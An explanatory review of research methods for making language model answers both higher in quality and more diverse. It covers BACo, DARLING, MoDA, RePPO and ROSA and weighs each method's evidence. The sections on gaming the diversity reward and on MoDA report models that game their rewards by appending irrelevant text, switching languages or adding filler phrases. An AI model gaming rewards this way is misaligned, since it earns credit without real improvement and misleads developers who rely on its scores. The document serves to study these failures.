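Several methods developed since 2025 raise quality and diversity at once. When a method does this with the same underlying model, the earlier version was inside the quality-diversity frontier, meaning that it could have been better on both. The result doesn't rule out a tradeoff along the frontier. For example, if a new method takes a model from 3 distinct answers out of 10 with an average quality of 6 to 4 distinct answers with an average quality of 7, getting to 5 distinct answers may still lower quality. Under an accurate scorer, adding distinct answers must eventually lower average quality, because once the model gives every answer that ties for the best, any other answer scores lower.

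A fair comparison also has to test each method at more than one setting. Suppose method A gives 3 distinct answers with a quality of 7, and method B gives 4 with a quality of 6.5. Neither is better in both quality and diversity. But if raising A's temperature enough to produce 4 distinct answers lowers its quality to 5, B is the better way to get that much diversity. Researchers therefore vary each method's settings, plot the results as a curve and compare the curves. If the curves cross, the better method depends on how much diversity a user wants. The quality scores should also come from something other than the reward model used in training.

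### Switching between models word by word

Wang and colleagues, who ran the Llama-3-8B pilot, compare curves in this way. Their method, BACo, combines a base model and its aligned version without training either one further. The best-performing version writes an answer as follows:

1. Both models predict the next token from the prompt and the text so far.
2. If the aligned model's likeliest token is punctuation or formatting, the aligned model writes it.
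3. Otherwise, the method checks how much probability the base model gives its own likeliest token. If this is below a threshold γ, the base model writes the next word. If not, the aligned model does.
4. The new word joins the text, and the process repeats.

For example, many places could plausibly follow "I suggest visiting", so the base model will probably generate the destination. Raising γ makes the base model generate more of the words, which increases diversity much as raising the temperature does.

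Wang and colleagues paired 11 measures of diversity with two of quality and calculated the area under each method's curve for every pair. Averaged over three datasets, the area was 0.403 for BACo and 0.261 for its strongest rival, in which an aligned model supplies some of the words in a base model's text. They also calculated each method's share of the combined frontier. On measures of diversity in meaning, BACo's share was 40.5% and that of the aligned model at various temperatures was 29.2%. On all measures together, the aligned model had the larger share, 39.0% against 32.7%. They attribute this to long, poor answers at high temperatures, which inflate measures of diversity in wording.

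The paper's summary figure is a joint gain of 21.3% in diversity and quality. It matches neither of these indicators (the area grew by 54%), so the curves are easier to interpret than the summary figure.

Mixing the two models seems to matter more than the rule for switching between them. On NoveltyBench, the area was 0.474 with the best rule and 0.451 with random switching, although the best rule contributed more of the frontier. Combining two aligned models gave an area of only 0.014. Part of that gap arises because changing γ hardly changes the output when two models are alike, so the curve is too short to enclose much area.

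BACo involves no training, so it can't have learned to exploit the Skywork reward model that scored it. The other quality measure is the text's probability under the aligned model, which should if anything favour the aligned model. Human ratings also support the result. At nearly equal reward, the four raters scored BACo's answers higher for quality (see the first section). They also judged its sets of answers more diverse in 79.0% of comparisons on NoveltyBench and 63.9% on WildChat, though they agreed with one another much less about diversity than about quality. This is good evidence that quality and diversity rose together at one setting, on 40 prompts. At higher values of γ, answers more often stop too early.

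### Multiplying quality by diversity

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, build diversity into training. Their method, DARLING, starts from GRPO, which samples several answers to a prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. A classifier first sorts the answers into clusters with the same meaning. An answer's diversity is the share of the other answers that lie outside its cluster, and its reward is

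reward = quality × diversity.

Suppose four jokes have quality scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the first two use the same pun. Each of those two differs from two of the other three jokes, so its diversity is 2/3, while the other two jokes each have a diversity of 1. DARLING multiplies quality by diversity, which gives rewards of 0.6, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7. It therefore makes the two similar jokes less likely, whereas ordinary GRPO would make them more likely.

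Multiplication only makes sense if quality has a meaningful zero, which Bradley–Terry scores lack. If all four quality scores were negative, multiplying by 2/3 would raise the repeated jokes' scores towards zero, rewarding the repetition.

Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 WildChat prompts and scored quality with the reward model Athene-RM-8B. In the table, the AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard figures are percentages of comparisons won, adjusted for length or style. The Arena-Hard figures cover creative writing, and EQ-Bench rates creative writing on an open-ended scale.

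| Model | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | EQ-Bench | Distinct answers out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 31.9 | 7.1 | 636 | 5.28 |
| GRPO | 48.7 | 61.1 | 659 | 2.08 |
| GRPO without rescaling | 52.6 | 68.1 | – | 2.28 |
| DARLING | 55.2 | 68.8 | 905 | 5.49 |

DARLING beats GRPO on every measure, but part of its lead in quality is unrelated to diversity. Standard GRPO divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation, which magnifies small and possibly meaningless differences. Li and colleagues dropped this rescaling from DARLING. When they also dropped it from GRPO, the gap on Arena-Hard shrank from 7.7 points to 0.7, well within the margin of error, but the large gain in diversity remained. On Arena-Hard's difficult general prompts, DARLING won 31.1% of comparisons and standard GRPO won 33.9%, a difference that could also be due to chance.

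The 70-billion-parameter Llama model improved in both quality and diversity over its starting point. Its AlpacaEval score rose from 44.6 to 80.4, and its number of distinct answers rose from 2.95 to 4.26. As temperature varied from 0.2 to 1.2, DARLING's curve lay above GRPO's at both model sizes.

Quality was judged by GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were independent of the reward model used in training. The diversity measure was less independent, because DARLING's classifier and NoveltyBench's were trained on the same human labels. People did not rate the answers in the main comparisons, and one of the paper's examples shows why they might disagree with the scores. A user asks for a single shop that sells leather wallets and adds that no reasoning is needed. The original 70-billion-parameter model answers "Amazon" four times. The DARLING version names three different shops in four answers,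 but adds an explanation each time.

The method also improved results in mathematics, where a program can check answers without human ratings. On four sets of competition problems, the share solved on the first attempt was 3.5 percentage points higher than with GRPO for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 1.9 points higher for a 14-billion-parameter one. With 128 attempts, the gains were 7.6 and 10.2 points. Li and colleagues think that rewarding different solutions during training helps a model discover methods it would otherwise have missed. If so, diversity can raise quality.

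### Gaming the diversity reward

A model can also earn a diversity reward without offering anything new. Li and colleagues tried replacing their classifier with a count of four-word sequences that appear in no other answer. On mathematics problems, the model learned to switch languages or add remarks about how hard the problem was. It solved slightly fewer problems on the first attempt than a model trained with ordinary GRPO.

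Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, found a similar problem with the school mathematics questions in GSM8K. They gave a model one reward for a correct final answer and another for diversity. The model learned to solve the question first and then add random or irrelevant text, which made its responses look different from one another. Their checker looked only at the final answer and didn't penalise the added text, so they replaced it with a reward model that scores the whole response.

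The formula for diversity can create loopholes of its own. If distance is one minus similarity, four unrelated answers have an average pairwise distance of 1. Two pairs of duplicates with opposite embeddings have an average of 1.33, although they contain only two ideas. Chen and colleagues instead use the determinant of the table of similarities, which is 1 for the four unrelated answers and 0 if any two are identical. (In practice they add a constant along the diagonal to keep training stable.)

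They tested both versions by sampling 100 travel recommendations from each model. The model trained on quality alone recommended Tokyo 97 times. The model trained with average distance recommended New Orleans or Asheville 85 times. The model trained with the determinant named 11 cities, though 45 of its answers were Budapest.

The evidence on quality is weaker. On GSM8K, the determinant method solved 76.3% of problems on the first attempt, compared with 76.8% for GRPO, but it did better than GRPO with ten attempts. On general instructions, its average reward was 5.92, compared with 5.65 for training on quality alone, but fell to 5.42 when the researchers doubled the weight on diversity. Another table in the paper gives 6.56 and 6.41 for what appear to be the same two settings, a discrepancy larger than the claimed gain. These scores also came from the reward model used in training. People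 compared the outputs on 18 prompts, but only for diversity.

### Rewarding diversity only above a threshold

One defence against gaming is to withhold the diversity reward from poor answers. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) does this with a method called MoDA. During training, the model answers each prompt six times, each time with an instruction such as "You are role 1" or "You are role 2". The roles have no descriptions, so the model has to learn how they should differ.

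To set the threshold, the researchers score five answers from the original model with a Skywork reward model. The threshold for that prompt is

τ = lowest score + α × (highest score − average score).

Every answer gets a quality reward that rises with its score and then levels off. An answer whose score reaches the threshold τ also gets a diversity reward equal to its distance from the most similar of the other five answers. Because only the nearest answer counts, one strange response can't make the whole group look diverse. Penalties discourage excessive length, changes of language and formatting tricks.

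The threshold τ can be low enough that an answer worse than the original model's average still qualifies. If the five original answers score 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, their average is 5, but with α at 0.5, τ is only 2 + 0.5 × 3, or 3.5.

An earlier abstract of *Forty Shades of Blue* reported that MoDA raised embedding diversity by 29.1% and general capability by 22.4%. The September 2026 version uses more tests and gives different figures. For Qwen3-8B without step-by-step reasoning, MoDA raised average embedding distance by 155.5% across four open-ended benchmarks and raised accuracy on seven general tests from 62.9% to 73.2%. The starting point is an aligned model, although the paper calls it a base model.

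The researchers measured the diversity gain with the role instructions and the accuracy gain without them, on different questions. These results suit a product in which users can switch diversity on when they want it, but they don't show that the varied answers are better. The scores for answers given with the roles are the relevant evidence for that. The benchmarks in the table use different quality scales.

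| Benchmark | Distance before | Distance after | Quality before | Quality after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoveltyBench | 0.224 | 0.470 | 4.58 | 5.47 |
| HypoBench (explaining data) | 0.144 | 0.547 | 4.03 | 3.80 |
| PreScience (proposing research) | 0.155 | 0.176 | 4.25 | 3.96 |

Without reasoning, quality and diversity rose together only on NoveltyBench. With reasoning switched on, quality fell on all three benchmarks that score it, most sharply on NoveltyBench, from 4.90 to 3.39. On the fourth benchmark, a set of open-ended requests with no quality score, the average distance between answers reached 0.909. Answers to unrelated requests are usually about that far apart, so it is doubtful that all of these answers were on topic.

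More than four fifths of the gain in general accuracy comes from two multiple-choice tests, HellaSwag (from 48.4% to 73.4%) and TruthfulQA (from 22.2% to 57.9%). The original model already scored 70.9% and 64.9% on these when it could reason first, so training may mainly have helped it use knowledge it already had. Both tests are independent of the reward model. NoveltyBench's quality score is less independent because it comes from an earlier Skywork model, and no human ratings support the results.

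The paper's examples show the method's appeal and its risk. When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, MoDA gave 40 different shades and the original model gave about 18. When asked for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books, the original model chose *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times out of six. The six roles named six different books, including *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*. However, *The Night Fire*, a crime novel by Michael Connelly, answers the question less well than *To Kill a Mockingbird*.

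Gaming of the reward model also persisted. GLM-4-9B, another model the researchers trained, learned to open its answers with needless phrases such as "As a model", because the reward model gives long answers higher scores. Its quality score on NoveltyBench fell from 4.14 to 2.70, and removing the phrases recovered less than half of the loss.

The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B with DARLING. The model's general accuracy was 62.9% before training, 62.7% after training on data like Li and colleagues', and 57.9% after training on MoDA's data. DARLING still increased diversity, but its gains in quality did not carry over to these tests.

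### Policies that repel one another

Instead of one model with several roles, a developer can train several separate models, or policies, to behave differently. Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a method called RePPO, which they published in October. It builds on a smooth alternative to the QD-score. If f is a policy's quality and b is a list of numbers describing its behaviour, the population's score is

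Σ fᵢ − Σ √(fᵢ fⱼ) · exp( −‖bᵢ − bⱼ‖² / ℓ² ),

where the second sum runs over all pairs of policies and ℓ sets how far apart two policies must be to count as different. Two identical policies of quality 9 score 18 − 9 = 9, the same as one alone. If they behave very differently, they score almost 18.

In each round of training, every policy attempts the task, and the program updates running averages of each policy's quality and behaviour. It then calculates which change in behaviour would move each policy away from its eight nearest neighbours, with stronger repulsion between good policies. It turns that direction into an extra reward and limits the reward's size. Finally, PPO, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, updates each policy on both the task reward and the extra reward.

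The exact formula can reward a policy for getting worse. Four identical policies of quality f form six pairs, so they score 4f − 6f = −2f. If one of them improves slightly, the total falls by half of that improvement. In practice this made training unstable, and policies fell into poor behaviour from which they could not easily recover. RePPO therefore always gives the task reward its full weight and uses the formula only for the repulsion.

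On standard control tasks, such as making a simulated body move, Hedayatian and colleagues report a strong balance of quality and diversity compared with earlier quality-diversity methods. On Atari games, RePPO matched ordinary PPO in quality and was substantially more diverse. The task's own score measures quality in these settings, so human ratings are unnecessary, and training and evaluating on the same score is less of a concern than with a learned reward model.

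They also used RePPO to fine-tune language models on mathematical reasoning, and describe this as the first demonstration that quality-diversity reinforcement learning can scale to such models. This shows that the approach works for language models, but does not by itself establish that it raises both quality and diversity. Mathematics also has checkable answers, so success there would not settle whether the approach works for stories or advice, which people would need to judge.

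### When a diversity bonus ranks a worse policy higher

The flaw that Hedayatian and colleagues had to work around is one case of a wider problem. In *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) argue that diversity bonuses can rank a worse policy above a better one. Suppose answer A is good, with a reward of 1, and answer B is worthless, with a reward of 0. An objective of DARLING's form multiplies each answer's reward by the chance that another sampled answer differs from it. A policy that always gives A scores 0, because its answers never differ. A policy that gives A 10% of the time and B 90% of the time scores 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so it ranks higher.

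The best policy under this objective still gives A and B equally often and never gives C. The concern is about what happens during training, before the policy reaches this optimum, or when the model doesn't know B. They make a related criticism of *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning*, by Hamid, Orney and colleagues, which uses a bonus that depends on the diversity of the whole set. They argue that even the best policy under that objective may not have the highest possible reward.

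How far the objection applies to DARLING depends on the rewards. DARLING's update compares each answer with the average of its group, and a wrong answer with a reward of 0 can never exceed that average. This may be why the method could improve mathematics. With graded rewards, however, training can favour a weaker answer because it is different. Suppose seven of eight answers are the same and have a quality of 1, while the eighth is different and has a quality of 0.3. Each of the seven differs from only one of the other seven answers, so its reward is 1/7, or 0.14. The eighth differs from all the others and keeps its full 0.3, so training makes it more likely. A threshold like MoDA's would prevent this only if it were set above 0.3.

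### Training on uncertain rewards

GX-Chen and colleagues propose to drop the bonus and train on many possible reward functions instead of one. Their argument is that variety is useful because the developer doesn't know what a user wants or whether a reward model is right. Their method, ROSA, samples n answers and a reward function R, and counts only the answer that R scores highest. The objective is the average of

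max( R(y₁), …, R(yₙ) )

over the possible reward functions and the model's answers. This is close to the situation of a user who sees several answers and picks one. With a single reward function, always giving the best answer is still optimal. With several, a mix can be better.

In the example, half of users accept only A and the other half accept only B. The table compares the two objectives for two sampled answers.

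| Policy | Answers that are A or B | Diversity bonus | ROSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 100% | 0 | 0.50 |
| A 10%, C 90% | 10% | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| A, B and C equally | 67% | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| A and B equally | 100% | 0.50 | 0.75 |

ROSA no longer ranks the policy that nearly always gives C above the one that always gives A. It still ranks an equal mix of all three answers above always giving A, so a policy that gives worthless answers more often can score higher. There is a reason for this ranking here, since half of users want B and the policy that always gives A never offers it. Moving probability from C to A or B always raises ROSA's objective, but it can lower the objective that uses the bonus.

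The mix also depends on how common each reward function is. Suppose 60% of users want A and 40% want B. If each user sees two answers, the best policy gives A 60% of the time. If each user sees four, it gives A about 53% of the time, because A is likely to appear among four answers even when the policy gives it less often. These results assume that each reward function accepts exactly one answer and that no two accept the same one.

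In one experiment, the researchers trained a model on mathematics problems with four reward functions, each of which accepted only correct solutions within a certain range of lengths. Ordinary training produced mostly medium-length solutions, while ROSA produced solutions in all four ranges and solved as many problems overall. In another experiment, eight judges each had a target answer for every problem, but only six, three or one of the judges had the correct answer. Models trained with ROSA were more accurate than those trained on the judges' average or with two methods that treat disagreement among judges cautiously. Accuracy was measured against known correct answers, independently of the faulty judges. Neither experiment used human raters, and the tasks were much narrower than open-ended requests.

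The method also needs a suitable set of reward functions. For a request such as a poem, a developer might use several reward models that represent different groups of annotators, like the calibrated sets that Halpern and colleagues trained. If all the reward models are biased against uncommon answers, ROSA will have the same bias.

### Short stories of similar length

Solati Dehkordi and Lampos also use a threshold in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, but they define diversity by features that readers might notice. They train a base model further on novels and stories, then restore its ability to follow instructions by adding 60% of the difference between the original aligned and base models' parameters. Adding a larger share improves quality but reduces diversity, so adjusting this percentage alone trades one for the other.

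The next stage is reinforcement learning, where each story receives a quality score based on three checks of whether it follows the prompt, is complete, and avoids comments about itself. A story that passes at least two checks also receives a reward for differing from nine other stories in genre, style, tone and the names it uses. The length penalty described earlier stops training from encouraging shorter stories.

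For Llama-3.1-8B, average quality rose from 0.922 to 0.990, and the average embedding distance between stories rose from 0.125 to 0.226. The average distance for human-written stories on the same prompts was 0.297. The researchers did not train on embedding distance, so it is a fairly independent check on diversity. The control on length also makes it unlikely that shorter stories explain the increase.

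Nearly all of the gain in quality comes from completeness, which rose from 0.726 to 0.985, while the score for following the prompt fell slightly. The evaluation mostly reuses the checks that supplied the training reward, and these test whether a story is finished and on topic, not whether it is worth reading. Applying the same reinforcement learning directly to the original aligned model raised quality just as much, to 0.994, with a much smaller gain in diversity. The extra diversity therefore wasn't needed for the improvement in quality, but didn't prevent it.

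Three people rated sets of five stories for each of 30 prompts on a scale from 1 to 5. They gave the method 4.02 for quality and 3.87 for diversity. Chen and colleagues' method, trained on the same prompts, received 4.01 and 2.82. A third method, which adds diversity to direct preference optimization, received 1.79 and 2.95, even though its stories had the highest embedding distance. Only 1.7% of its stories were complete, and the researchers suggest that people are reluctant to call a set of poor stories diverse. The raters did not see stories from the original aligned model, so their scores confirm an advantage over the two other methods but not an improvement over that model.
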